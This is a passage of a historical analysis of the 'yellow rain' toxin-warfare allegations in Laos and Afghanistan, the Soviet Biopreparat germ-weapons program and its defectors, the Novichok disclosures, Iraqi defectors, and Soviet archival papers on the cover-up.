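### Pollen and bees

For almost three years, American laboratories tested the yellow spots for poisons without identifying the spots' main ingredient. In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powders, and all of them were mostly pollen.

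American officials concluded that Soviet weapons makers had added the pollen on purpose. Sharon Watson, an Army intelligence analyst, called the result a "very clever mixture" and said that dried pollen would blow about and carry the toxin into people's lungs. The samples, however, did not tend to disperse. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the grains came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory would have produced a far more uniform mixture.

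In April 1983, Meselson and a colleague gathered 35 specialists to discuss the problem. One of them suggested consulting Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and Seeley recognised the spots as bee droppings. Later tests supported him by showing that the pollen grains in the samples were empty shells, as they are after a bee has digested the contents.

In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand to find out whether bees could produce anything like rain. Near Chiang Mai they saw great numbers of bees suddenly leave their nests and fly too high to notice easily. For several minutes droppings fell over an acre or more, leaving hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. The following month, a similar shower fell on two members of an American government team. Some Hmong who said they had witnessed chemical attacks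 identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison.

People had made the same mistake before. In 1976, villagers in Jiangsu province, China, reported "yellow rain", and some believed that aircraft had sprayed it. Chinese scientists found pollen in the drops and no sign of poisoning among the villagers, and concluded that the drops came from bees.

The bee explanation accounts for the yellow material very well, but not for the illnesses and deaths. For those, Meselson and Robinson point to tropical disease, explosions, smoke and tear gas, all of which were common in the war zones. The two explanations are stronger together, because if the substance that witnesses identified as the poison was harmless, something else must have caused their symptoms.

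### Going back to the witnesses

In November 1983, the State and Defense Departments sent a team to Thailand to check the refugees' accounts. The team interviewed earlier witnesses again and looked for other people from the same places. One man had said he saw chemical attacks on a village "with his own eyes", but when the team asked how he could have seen them while fighting in the distant jungle, he said others had told him. Three neighbouring families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, although earlier interviewers had often recorded an exact day. A former resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos were alleged, said he had never seen one.

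The team investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical evidence of chemical weapons in any of them. Robinson and colleagues found that only five of 217 interviews matched the set of symptoms that Haig's report had described as typical. In November 1985 the team reported to Washington that the information on Laos was "too incomplete or implausible on which to base conclusions". The US government never publicly acknowledged this.

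Investigators also had no confirmed chemical munition, although more than half of the interviews that Haig summarised mentioned rockets and the Hmong collected many samples of the supposed poison. This absence is more striking because an attack would have needed so much toxin. Inhaled T-2 is about as lethal as phosgene, a First World War gas, for which armies planned to use 7 to 70 grams per square metre to injure or kill 30 per cent of the people in a target area. At that rate, an attack on ten hectares would need 0.7 to 7 tonnes of toxin.

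### Katz and Singer's reanalysis

Rebecca Katz, a public health researcher who also advised the State Department, and Burton Singer, a Princeton statistician, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents and more than 800 published documents, and interviewed 48 people. Their database covered 766 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1985.

They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, such as medical records, autopsies and intelligence reports, and rated each block's reliability as high, medium or low. They then judged how strongly each block supported three hypotheses: a deliberate attack, a natural event, or a fabrication or misunderstanding. They combined the two ratings into a score from 0 (unreliable evidence with a weak link to the hypothesis) to 10 (reliable evidence with a strong link). The average score was 7.64 for a deliberate attack, 5.42 for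 a natural event and 3 for fabrication or misunderstanding.

Katz and Singer found that refugees' reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, including evidence of battles and aircraft flights, more than 60 per cent of the time. A quarter of the alleged attacks did not come from the air, and many witnesses described colours other than yellow. Katz and Singer consider the interviews from 1983 onwards less reliable, because by then refugees knew they could benefit from claiming to be victims.

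The main weakness of their method is that they counted evidence as support for a hypothesis if it fit, without considering whether it would look different if the hypothesis were false. They rated the reports of attacks as strong support for a deliberate attack and no support for a misunderstanding, but people who mistook bee droppings for poison would also have reported attacks. Aircraft flights pose a similar problem. The Hmong were under air attack, so planes would often have been nearby whether or not they carried toxins. None of the 12 blocks covered things that investigators had looked for and failed to find, such as chemical munitions.

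The scoring also counts natural causes and human error as competing explanations, although the sceptical explanation combines them. It holds that bees left the spots, war and disease caused the illnesses, and frightened people connected the two. The joint team re-interviewed some of the earlier witnesses and found hearsay in accounts that predated its arrival.

Katz and Singer acknowledge that personal judgement affects the ratings, and published the ratings so that others could substitute their own. They tested the method on Sverdlovsk, where it correctly indicated an accident at a weapons facility, and on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law & Order*. These are weak tests of a method meant for a case whose solution nobody knows. Katz and Singer's conclusion is narrower than Haig's accusation. They believe someone used chemical or toxin weapons, but they could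 not identify the substance or establish who was responsible.

The dispute has continued, partly because the bee explanation can sound like a dismissal of Hmong suffering. Mai Der Vang, a poet and daughter of Hmong refugees, read thousands of declassified pages and was not convinced by that explanation, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. The killing and displacement of the Hmong are well documented, but on the narrower charge of toxin warfare the sceptics have the better case, because their explanation accounts for the samples, the failed laboratory tests and the witnesses' mistakes.

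### Afghanistan

American officials also accused Soviet forces of using trichothecenes in Afghanistan. Bee droppings cannot explain these reports, since nobody has observed bees defecating en masse there. The colour yellow featured in only 20 per cent of the reports from Afghanistan, compared with almost 70 per cent of those from Laos.

The Afghan charge is still unproven. Katz and Singer counted 69 alleged attacks, far fewer than in Southeast Asia. The main physical evidence was a Soviet gas mask that American officials obtained near Kabul in 1981 and that reportedly had T-2 on its surface. Moulds produce T-2 naturally, so a trace on one mask is poor evidence of a weapon without records of where the mask had been, comparison samples or confirmation by a second laboratory. The joint American team spent two weeks in Pakistan in October 1985 and could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion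 about whether anyone had used chemical or toxin weapons. There is also much less evidence against the Afghan charge than against the Southeast Asian one, because investigators did less work on Afghanistan.

### What insiders and archives have added

Insiders greatly changed what was known about the Sverdlovsk leak by describing the weapons program behind it, including the work hidden in Biopreparat. They have not provided similar evidence about yellow rain. Meselson and Robinson, who cite an interview with Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, found no evidence that the Soviet program had worked on trichothecenes.

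Vietnamese soldiers were better placed to know about attacks in Laos and Cambodia. A former CIA officer who served in Southeast Asia from 1981 to 1983 wrote that he and his colleagues questioned hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, some of whom had fought in the relevant battles. None knew anything about chemical or biological weapons. One apparent insider, a Laotian pilot, had supported the charge, saying he had fired rockets with coloured smoke that he "surmised" was poison. An American Air Force pilot who questioned him again thought the rockets very unlikely to have held chemical agents and suspected that they had scattered small metal darts.

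Katz and Singer reply that a lack of evidence does not show that no attacks took place, and that some former Soviet or Vietnamese officer may still know the truth. That is possible, particularly if a small program existed outside Biopreparat. But hundreds of attacks would have involved pilots, ground crews, suppliers and factory workers in several countries. Much has been revealed about other Soviet weapons, yet not one participant has been confirmed, which counts against an operation on that scale.

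### Access, laboratories and witnesses

Meselson found the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak plausible when he could only question physicians in Moscow and the United States, but he rejected it once his team could work in the city. The visit came 13 years after the outbreak and depended on a change of government, but there were still graves, tissue samples and families who remembered where the victims had worked. Western investigators never had comparable access to Laos. They worked mainly in Thailand, and Phu Bia was about 80 kilometres inside Laos, so they could not search for munitions or examine the dead soon after an alleged attack.

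Independent laboratories did most to undermine the yellow rain charge, because they could test portions of the same samples. Those samples have since been destroyed and can't be retested. The Sverdlovsk tissue survived, and geneticists were still learning from it in 2016. A government that bases an accusation on laboratory evidence therefore has a strong reason to divide its samples, send them to several laboratories and keep some for future methods.

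Investigators relied on witnesses in both cases but asked them different kinds of questions. Guillemin's interviewers asked families where a victim had lived, worked and spent the first week of April. A widow could answer correctly even if she believed that tainted meat had killed her husband, and the team could check her answer against other records. The early interviewers in Thailand asked refugees about chemical attacks, which required them to judge what had caused their illnesses. Many Hmong probably reported accurately that yellow drops had fallen and that people nearby had died. American officials told the world that the drops had caused the deaths before they had tested that theory.

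## Defectors, insiders and the hidden weapons programs

Meselson's team traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax to a military laboratory by mapping the victims, but the map could not show the laboratory's purpose or how many others like it existed. Most of that information came from insiders who defected, published or testified. Their accounts did more than satellite imagery to change what Western governments believed about Soviet germ weapons. But the insiders also passed on rumours, and outsiders still cannot check some of their most alarming claims.

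### What Western intelligence knew before October 1989

The first detailed reports on Soviet biological weapons came from prisoners. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned captured Soviet soldiers who had worked at military facilities. In 1945 two of these officers passed what they had learned to the Americans. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds much of it useful, though some was wrong. For instance, the Germans suspected an institute called Mikrob but placed it near Moscow. It was in Saratov, about 750 kilometres away (Zilinskas 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*).

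German files also pointed to Vozrozhdeniye, a remote island in the Aral Sea that was the Soviet Union's main open-air test site for germ weapons. American analysts had overhead photographs of it from 1957, and the buildings and security looked military. But Smithson reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that in 1965 they declined to call it a biological test site. They expected such a site to look like an American one, but the test grids were small and unlike those at American proving grounds, there was no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed Vozrozhdeniye only as a "candidate".

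In 1969, CIA analysts judged that the Soviet Union was researching germ weapons and had some ability to retaliate with them. They thought Soviet generals doubted the weapons' value because the effects were slow and unpredictable. However, Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his 1985 memoir that the military had opposed giving up such weapons and had accepted the BWC because nobody would be able to check compliance. Shevchenko knew the attitudes of officials in Moscow but could not say what particular laboratories were doing.

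The Defense Intelligence Agency had better local information on Sverdlovsk. By March 1980 it had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a physician who had spoken with colleagues treating the victims. They correctly reported that military reservists had died of inhaled anthrax and that officials had then begun to blame tainted meat. They also mentioned a loud bang, and the agency read far too much into it. By 1986 it was writing that an explosion had probably released 10 kilograms of dry anthrax, more than 10,000 times the amount that Meselson's team later estimated.

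By the 1980s, American agencies had linked at least seven military facilities to the Soviet biological weapons program. They had identified the council that supervised it and concluded from scientific publications that Soviet researchers were trying to alter germs genetically. All of this was broadly right, but few people trusted it. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the program, rate American intelligence on it as meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their findings.

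British analysts were more confident. Christopher Davis, a doctor on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed that a substantial secret program existed. He concedes that they lacked details, especially about the weapons. Davis has an interest in defending his service's record, but the American reports also fit his description of analysts who suspected correctly with little evidence.

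### Pasechnik, Alibek and other witnesses

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. In late October 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence flew him to England and, as Hoffman reports, quietly shared his account with the United States, while officials in Moscow decided to keep hiding the program. The public first heard of him in 1994, when a British newspaper told his story.

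Davis helped question Pasechnik and remembers his heart sinking when he read the first message about him. British officials had debated whether any Soviet program was tactical, for use on the battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a whole war. Pasechnik described work on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and are better suited to attacking cities than troops. He also described research on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and a secret network that had operated across the Soviet Union since the early 1970s.

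Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, had a wider view of the program. A physician and army colonel, he had run a large anthrax plant before becoming first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988. In December 1991, he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that a general had threatened to dismiss subordinates who failed to find evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none, resigned from the army in January 1992 and moved to the United States later that year. After American officials questioned him at length, he published a memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

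The microbiologist Igor Domaradskij stayed in Russia and published his memoir there in 1995. He had helped plan Biopreparat's research, and in 1975 its supervising council approved his proposal for genetically altering germs. Serguei Popov, who had worked on some of the most advanced projects, moved to the West and gave interviews. These men had worked in different parts of the organisation, so researchers could compare their accounts.

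### A weapons program behind a civilian front

Biopreparat grew out of an attempt to rescue Soviet biology. From the 1930s until 1964, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, suppressed genetics. This also harmed the germ weapons program. Domaradskij claimed that the program accomplished so little in the 1960s that military commanders considered ending it.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who became vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, knew that Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms. He persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed the same techniques for weapons. Zilinskas describes this as playing "the military card" to bring genetic engineering into Soviet science. Alibek and Handelman write that Ovchinnikov appealed to the self-interest of the people who ran a militarised economy, and gave private lectures on genetics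 to Leonid Brezhnev.

Accounts of the program's founding differ slightly. Smithson dates the decree that began the modern program to 1971 and the one that created Biopreparat to 1973, while Alibek dates both to 1973. The Russian government still keeps the decrees secret, so the dates rest on witnesses' memories and historians' reconstructions. All the accounts date Biopreparat to after April 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the BWC.

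On paper, Biopreparat made medicines, vaccines and other biological products. A general, Yuri Kalinin, ran it, and most of its money and direction came from the Defence Ministry's Fifteenth Directorate. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, estimates that genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The main institutes divided the work among them:

- Obolensk, south of Moscow, studied bacteria.
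- Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia, studied viruses.
- Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad developed equipment and production techniques.
- Lyubuchany, near Moscow, studied the immune system and germs that resisted antibiotics.
- Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, developed production methods and could make anthrax in bulk.

The Defence Ministry had its own older institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The agriculture ministry ran a separate program, called Ekology, against crops and livestock. Health ministry institutes that fought plague supplied dangerous strains they had collected in the field, often without knowing what Biopreparat wanted them for.

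The civilian front gave officials an innocent explanation for almost everything. Fermenters, the tanks in which factories grow microbes, are dual-use, with both permitted and forbidden purposes. Davis told Frontline that Soviet officials could plead commercial secrecy if foreigners asked to see more. Officials also prepared cover stories, which they called "legends", for use at home. They would tell a curious local official that an institute's work was secret because it involved defence against germ weapons.

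The staff heard different stories too. New scientists usually believed they were doing ordinary research. As they gained clearance, their superiors told them first that the work was defensive, then that it was for weapons, and finally what some of the weapons were. Alibek's recruiter visited his medical school in 1975, spoke vaguely of "biological defense" and told him not to mention the meeting even to his parents. Alibek later carried two identity documents, one as a civilian scientist and one as an army officer.

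Soviet officials justified the work by saying that the United States was doing the same. It wasn't, but in the late 1960s American agencies had run a deception campaign that falsely implied a secret American program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced existing Soviet suspicions. Alibek shared those suspicions until he saw the abandoned American sites.

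### Agents, staff and production

Alibek told Frontline that the Soviet program had completed smallpox, plague, anthrax, tularemia, brucellosis and Venezuelan equine encephalitis weapons, and had later begun work on others, including the Marburg virus. Davis gives a similar list and adds glanders, a disease of horses that also infects people. Both say smallpox and plague were for strategic attacks.

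The numbers need more care, because different authors often rely on the same witness. Smithson's total of about 65,000 employees, for example, relies heavily on Alibek, so it does not independently confirm his figure. Davis drew on what Pasechnik told him, but he published in 1999, seven years after Alibek began talking to American officials, so his account may not be independent of Alibek's.

| Estimate | Given by | Other support |
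|---|---|---|
| More than 60,000 staff in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them in Biopreparat | Alibek | Partial. Davis gives a similar total but puts at least 50,000 in Biopreparat |
| 52 Biopreparat sites, including garages and workshops | Davis | Partial. Alibek counts more than 40 |
| At least 1.5 billion roubles for Biopreparat's first 15 years | Davis | None |
| Nearly $1 billion for the whole program in 1990 | Alibek | None |
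| 20 tonnes of plague and 20 tonnes of smallpox in storage | Alibek | None |
| Capacity for 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months at Stepnogorsk | Smithson, from several accounts | Good. Western visitors later saw the plant |

The two spending figures are hard to reconcile. Davis's minimum averages 100 million roubles a year, far less than a billion dollars even at the generous official exchange rate. The Defence Ministry's own institutes and rising costs might explain part of the gap, but no published budget resolves the discrepancy.

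Tonnages are also poor measures of military strength. Davis reports that the American plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons of agent a month. Stepnogorsk could have made less than half that amount in ten months. The figures may mix liquid and dried material, which differ greatly in strength. Davis writes that the Soviet program "dwarfed" the old American one. It was larger in staff, number of sites and range of research, but these figures do not show that it could produce more.

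A large production capacity doesn't imply a large stockpile. Stepnogorsk had ten 20,000-litre fermenters, and Soviet planners could keep them ready for war without running them. This made the program harder to detect, because a plant on standby contained little that a pharmaceutical factory would not have.

### Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

Vil Mirzayanov, an insider in the Soviet chemical weapons program, was a chemist at a secret institute in Moscow. His job was to make sure that foreign spies could not detect the institute's work from traces in its air and waste water, so he knew unusually well what it was making. He published an article in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but few people noticed it. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a nerve agent more powerful than any in the known arsenals. Such agents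 later became known as Novichok, Russian for "newcomer".

Mirzayanov added that the work had continued while Soviet and Russian leaders were promising chemical disarmament. The Russian authorities arrested him the following month and tried him behind closed doors for revealing state secrets, which made his story more credible. They dropped the case in 1994, and he later emigrated to the United States.

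The work he described did not breach any treaty in force at the time:

- The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical weapons.
- The BWC only committed its members to negotiate about chemical weapons.
- A US-Soviet agreement of June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of the existing ones never took force.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does ban development, opened for signature in January 1993 and took force in April 1997. Russia ratified it that November.

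The Soviet Union had therefore been secretive and misleading without violating a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1987 that his country had stopped making chemical weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Mirzayanov's account.

From 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention banned the Novichok agents along with every other poison meant for use as a weapon, whether or not the text named it. But its routine declarations and inspections depend on lists of chemicals, called schedules, and the Novichok agents were not on them. Governments acted only after the attack of March 2018 in Salisbury, England, in which a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add the agents to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. They adopted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands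 and another from Russia. The change took effect in June 2020, almost 28 years after the article in *Moscow News*.

### What insiders added and how others checked it

Alibek argues in *Biohazard* that only first-hand information can prove that a country has a biological weapons program. The Soviet case largely supports him. At Stepnogorsk, a satellite could photograph the bunkers, but the main buildings gave no outward sign of the factory inside. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews than from declassified American records, though agencies may hold useful reports they have not released.

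Insiders were most valuable for revealing the purpose of biological work, which determines whether it violates the BWC. For example, after smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Alibek says he asked the Soviet health minister to move the Moscow stock to Vector because Vector was already working on smallpox weapons and needed a legitimate reason to have the virus. An outsider who learned of the move would have seen only one research institute sending samples to another.

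To check these accounts, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former program scientists and dozens of other people, and Smithson interviewed more than a hundred scientists and visited 16 facilities. Comparing accounts exposes individual mistakes and inventions, but it is less effective against shared rumours. Biopreparat scientists learned much of what they knew about the military side from military colleagues, sometimes in casual conversation, so several of them could honestly repeat the same false story.

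An American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and found equipment that matched Pasechnik's description. Soviet papers and official admissions later confirmed that an illegal program had existed. This evidence ruled out the possibility that Pasechnik and Alibek had invented the whole story, though it could not verify every detail.

American officials did not always assess defectors' accounts well. Alibek recalls that his first questioners were more interested in counting weapons and facilities than in new types of germ. One Army scientist dismissed his account of genetically altered germs as "sheer fantasy". Attitudes changed after William Patrick, a veteran of the old American program, joined the sessions. Patrick knew from experience which technical claims were plausible, but plausibility could not prove that Soviet scientists had done what Alibek described.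 Popov says American officials first questioned him eight years after he arrived, and then asked mainly whether other countries might obtain materials from four Soviet sites.

### What the insiders did not know

The best-known witnesses came from Biopreparat and knew less about the Defence Ministry's own work. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about its program, and he called the military part "larger and more important" than Biopreparat. The usual staff estimates put the military part at about 15,000 people, fewer than Biopreparat had. But he is probably right about its importance, because the ministry stored the weapons, tested them and would have decided how to use them. Outsiders have never inspected the ministry's three main institutes.

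Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the highest-level decisions. Alibek says the General Staff officers he met in 1988 did not tell him which cities they planned to attack, and he did not ask. In *Biohazard* he writes that New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up at later meetings. When Frontline asked him about targets, he said only that "we can assume" they included cities like New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, which is closer to an inference than to a memory of a war plan.

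Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, whom it meant to attack or in what circumstances. Davis and Smithson both describe a doctrine that matched particular germs to particular targets, but their evidence comes largely from people who made the weapons. These people may have known what range and payload the military ordered without knowing when it would use the weapons.

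### Alibek's disputed claims

Alibek's most contested claim concerns the SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile with up to ten warheads. He describes a meeting in the winter of 1988 where a general told him the leadership had decided to arm SS-18s with germs. Three colonels asked how long it would take to prepare enough anthrax, and Alibek calculated ten to fourteen days.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system. The subject reportedly did not come up in Alibek's American debriefings, which is surprising for something so important. The meeting may still have taken place, since a plan can reach the stage of calculations and go no further. But the evidence does not support Smithson's presentation of the SS-18 as a biological weapon the Soviet Union could have used. Davis goes further,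 writing that multiple-warhead missiles carrying plague were available before 1985. He gives no source, and the date is hard to reconcile with Alibek's statement that nobody had considered the SS-18 for germs before 1988.

The stockpile is also in dispute. The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could make or did make each year. But Stepnogorsk's capacity astonished visitors, so he was probably closer to the truth about the factories than the agencies had thought. His figures for stored plague and smallpox are less certain, because he says the Defence Ministry kept the stocks at its own sites and destroyed them in the late 1980s, so nobody can now measure them.

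Alibek's claim about Afghanistan is weaker. He says a senior officer told him that Soviet aircraft had attacked guerrillas with glanders at least once between 1982 and 1984. When he repeated this to American officials, one said there had been unexplained outbreaks of disease among the guerrillas, but outbreaks are common in war. Alibek had no part in the alleged attack and acknowledges that he only heard about it. Without a document, a participant or a medical sample to support it, the story remains a rumour.

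There is better evidence that Soviet scientists tried to combine smallpox with other viruses, but it is unclear how far they got. Vector's director admitted only to experiments with vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine. Davis, who generally believed Alibek, thought the smallpox work was probably at the edge of what Soviet scientists could do. Research on vaccinia can be a step towards altering smallpox or a legitimate way to develop vaccines, so published papers cannot settle the question.

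Alibek later worked in biodefence and argued for more spending on it, which gave him a professional interest in the threat. This is a reason to check his claims but not to reject them. He is most reliable on the work he managed, such as anthrax production, and less reliable on missiles, war plans and operations that others described to him.

### Why exposure took about fifteen years

Biopreparat had existed for sixteen years when Pasechnik defected, even though tens of thousands of people worked in the program. Most knew only their own part, and supervisors told scientists not to discuss their work with neighbouring laboratories. The KGB watched them constantly. This secrecy also hampered the research. The Arms Control Association contrasts the Soviet program with the American one, which had benefited from open exchange among its scientists.

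Many employees guessed the truth anyway. Domaradskij thought only someone very naive could have missed the purpose of the work. But employees had no safe way to act on what they knew. Censors controlled the press, the Soviet parliament approved whatever the party put before it, and people who tried to leave feared for themselves and their families. Only a few trusted scientists could travel abroad. Pasechnik was one of them, and his trip to France gave him a chance to defect.

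Western governments had also weakened their own ability to detect the Soviet program. Davis writes that after the United States abandoned its germ weapons in 1969, intelligence agencies closed desks, cut budgets and let specialists retire or move to other work. By 1979 a senior British official was describing the threat as nebulous. With few experts and no inspectors, Western governments had nobody well placed to connect the physicians' reports from Sverdlovsk, the odd buildings in satellite photographs and the gaps in Soviet scientific publishing.

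### Two Iraqi defectors

Two cases from Iraq show how much depends on checking what a defector says. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had directed Iraq's biological weapons program. He fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995, and Alibek credits him with revealing the program's extent. But United Nations inspectors had already uncovered much of it. They had learned that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, supposedly for its health ministry. This was far more than hospitals could have needed. On 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, though it still denied putting them into weapons.

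Iraq dropped that second denial after Kamel defected. Iraqi officials, expecting him to talk, admitted that they had filled bombs and missile warheads, and they led inspectors to a large collection of documents. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991, which later evidence supports. Before the 2003 war, American and British officials cited him as an authority on Iraq's weapons but did not mention his statement about their destruction.

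The other defector, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named "Curveball", invented a story that he had helped build germ weapons laboratories on trucks. American analysts relied on it in October 2002 when they wrote, with "high confidence", that Iraq had an active and growing germ weapons program. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003 as part of the case for war. After the invasion, investigators found neither the laboratories nor an active program.

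There was some reason to take Curveball's claim about the trucks seriously. Davis had listed mobile production units among the aims of the Soviet program, and Western agencies had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991. But Pasechnik had held a known post at a real institute, and other people and site visits supported his account. Curveball was the only source for his claim, and German intelligence did not let American officers question him directly until after the invasion. Satellite photographs showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks took through one site, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put it up to deceive them.

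## Soviet documents and official admissions

Pasechnik and Alibek had inside knowledge of the germ weapons program, but neither was among the few leaders who decided its future. Those leaders' papers show how Soviet officials kept the program secret after Pasechnik defected, and how they misled one another as well as the West. The papers contain almost nothing about why the program began.

### The Katayev papers

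Most of the available papers come from Vitaly Katayev, the party official who noted privately in 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. Katayev had designed missiles in Ukraine before he joined the Central Committee's staff in Moscow in 1974. He kept handwritten journals for nearly two decades and collected thousands of pages of official documents. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution, an archive and research centre at Stanford University, acquired the collection in 2002 (Porfirenko, 2007, *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*). It fills 20 boxes. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009), Katayev had deposited half of the material at Hoover, and the journalist David Hoffman arranged for the rest to leave Russia.

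Katayev was one of two deputies to Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the military industry. His notes also cover the "Five", a group that settled Soviet positions on arms control. It brought together the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Central Committee and the commission in charge of weapons development. Katayev could therefore follow the ministries' arguments, which the public never heard.

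The collection is patchy, some of its documents are only drafts, and items can be hard to find. Podvig (2021) translated a note on mobile missiles that he could not find in the archive's guide. The guide lists most of the papers on biological weapons among files on chemical weapons talks. It also describes a report to Gorbachev dated 15 May 1990 as concerning chemical weapons, but the report is probably Zaikov's letter of that date about biological weapons.

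The most serious gap is the Defence Ministry's archive, which is still closed. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that all documents from the time about the offensive program remained classified. That seems to be true of the military's records, but not of the papers Katayev saved. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) relies on Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which contain no founding decree or war plan.

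Some records may no longer exist. Yablokov (1991), Boris Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, wrote to Yeltsin in December 1991 that, according to the KGB, officials had destroyed the documents on the Sverdlovsk outbreak under a government decree of 4 December 1990. Western experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The KGB had its own reasons to say the documents were gone, so its claim does not prove that they are.

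### The argument over Sverdlovsk

After Pasechnik fled in October 1989, Soviet officials expected awkward questions. President George H. W. Bush asked none when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December, but foreigners and Soviet citizens were still asking about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. A draft memorandum of 19 December records the decision to keep blaming natural causes. Hoffman points out that it also contains a hint that the military compound might have been involved.

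The Foreign Ministry then suggested a little more openness. On 5 January 1990 it circulated a draft Central Committee resolution to 15 people. Under the draft, Soviet representatives would tell Western governments that the outbreak was under investigation and would exchange some information about biological weapons with the United States. This was far from a confession, but Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected strongly five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons.

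Yazov's second argument gives him away. If those statements had been true, an honest exchange would have supported them.

Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was dropped from the resolution. Two Central Committee staff members complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Katayev, who was then helping to maintain the cover-up that his papers later exposed.

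Less than three months earlier, Karpov's minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. But satellites had exposed the radar, while Biopreparat still had its civilian front, and Soviet officials could hope that it would keep hiding the weapons work.

### The protest of May 1990 and the Soviet reply

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. They told Shevardnadze's first deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh, that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Bessmertnykh took detailed notes. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but notes from the time are better evidence, and he also says the long series of Western complaints began in May.

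Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and Zaikov replied the next day in a letter also addressed to Shevardnadze. He conceded a good deal, including that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had 12 "recipes" for biological weapons and the means to use them. But Hoffman finds Zaikov's account of the program's history and activities very selective, and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

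Two days after the letter, Shevardnadze took US Secretary of State James Baker to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also had one of the Defence Ministry's biological institutes. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a short paper on the Soviet program. Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". If Shevardnadze had read Zaikov's letter, he already knew that it was so. Baker later told PBS that he only vaguely remembered the conversation, and that American officials had probably begun raising the subject in late 1990 or early 1991. The dated Soviet papers help correct memories like this.

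Bush discussed the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to prepare the answer Shevardnadze would give Baker in Siberia on 1 August. Their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and deny that any current activity breached the BWC.

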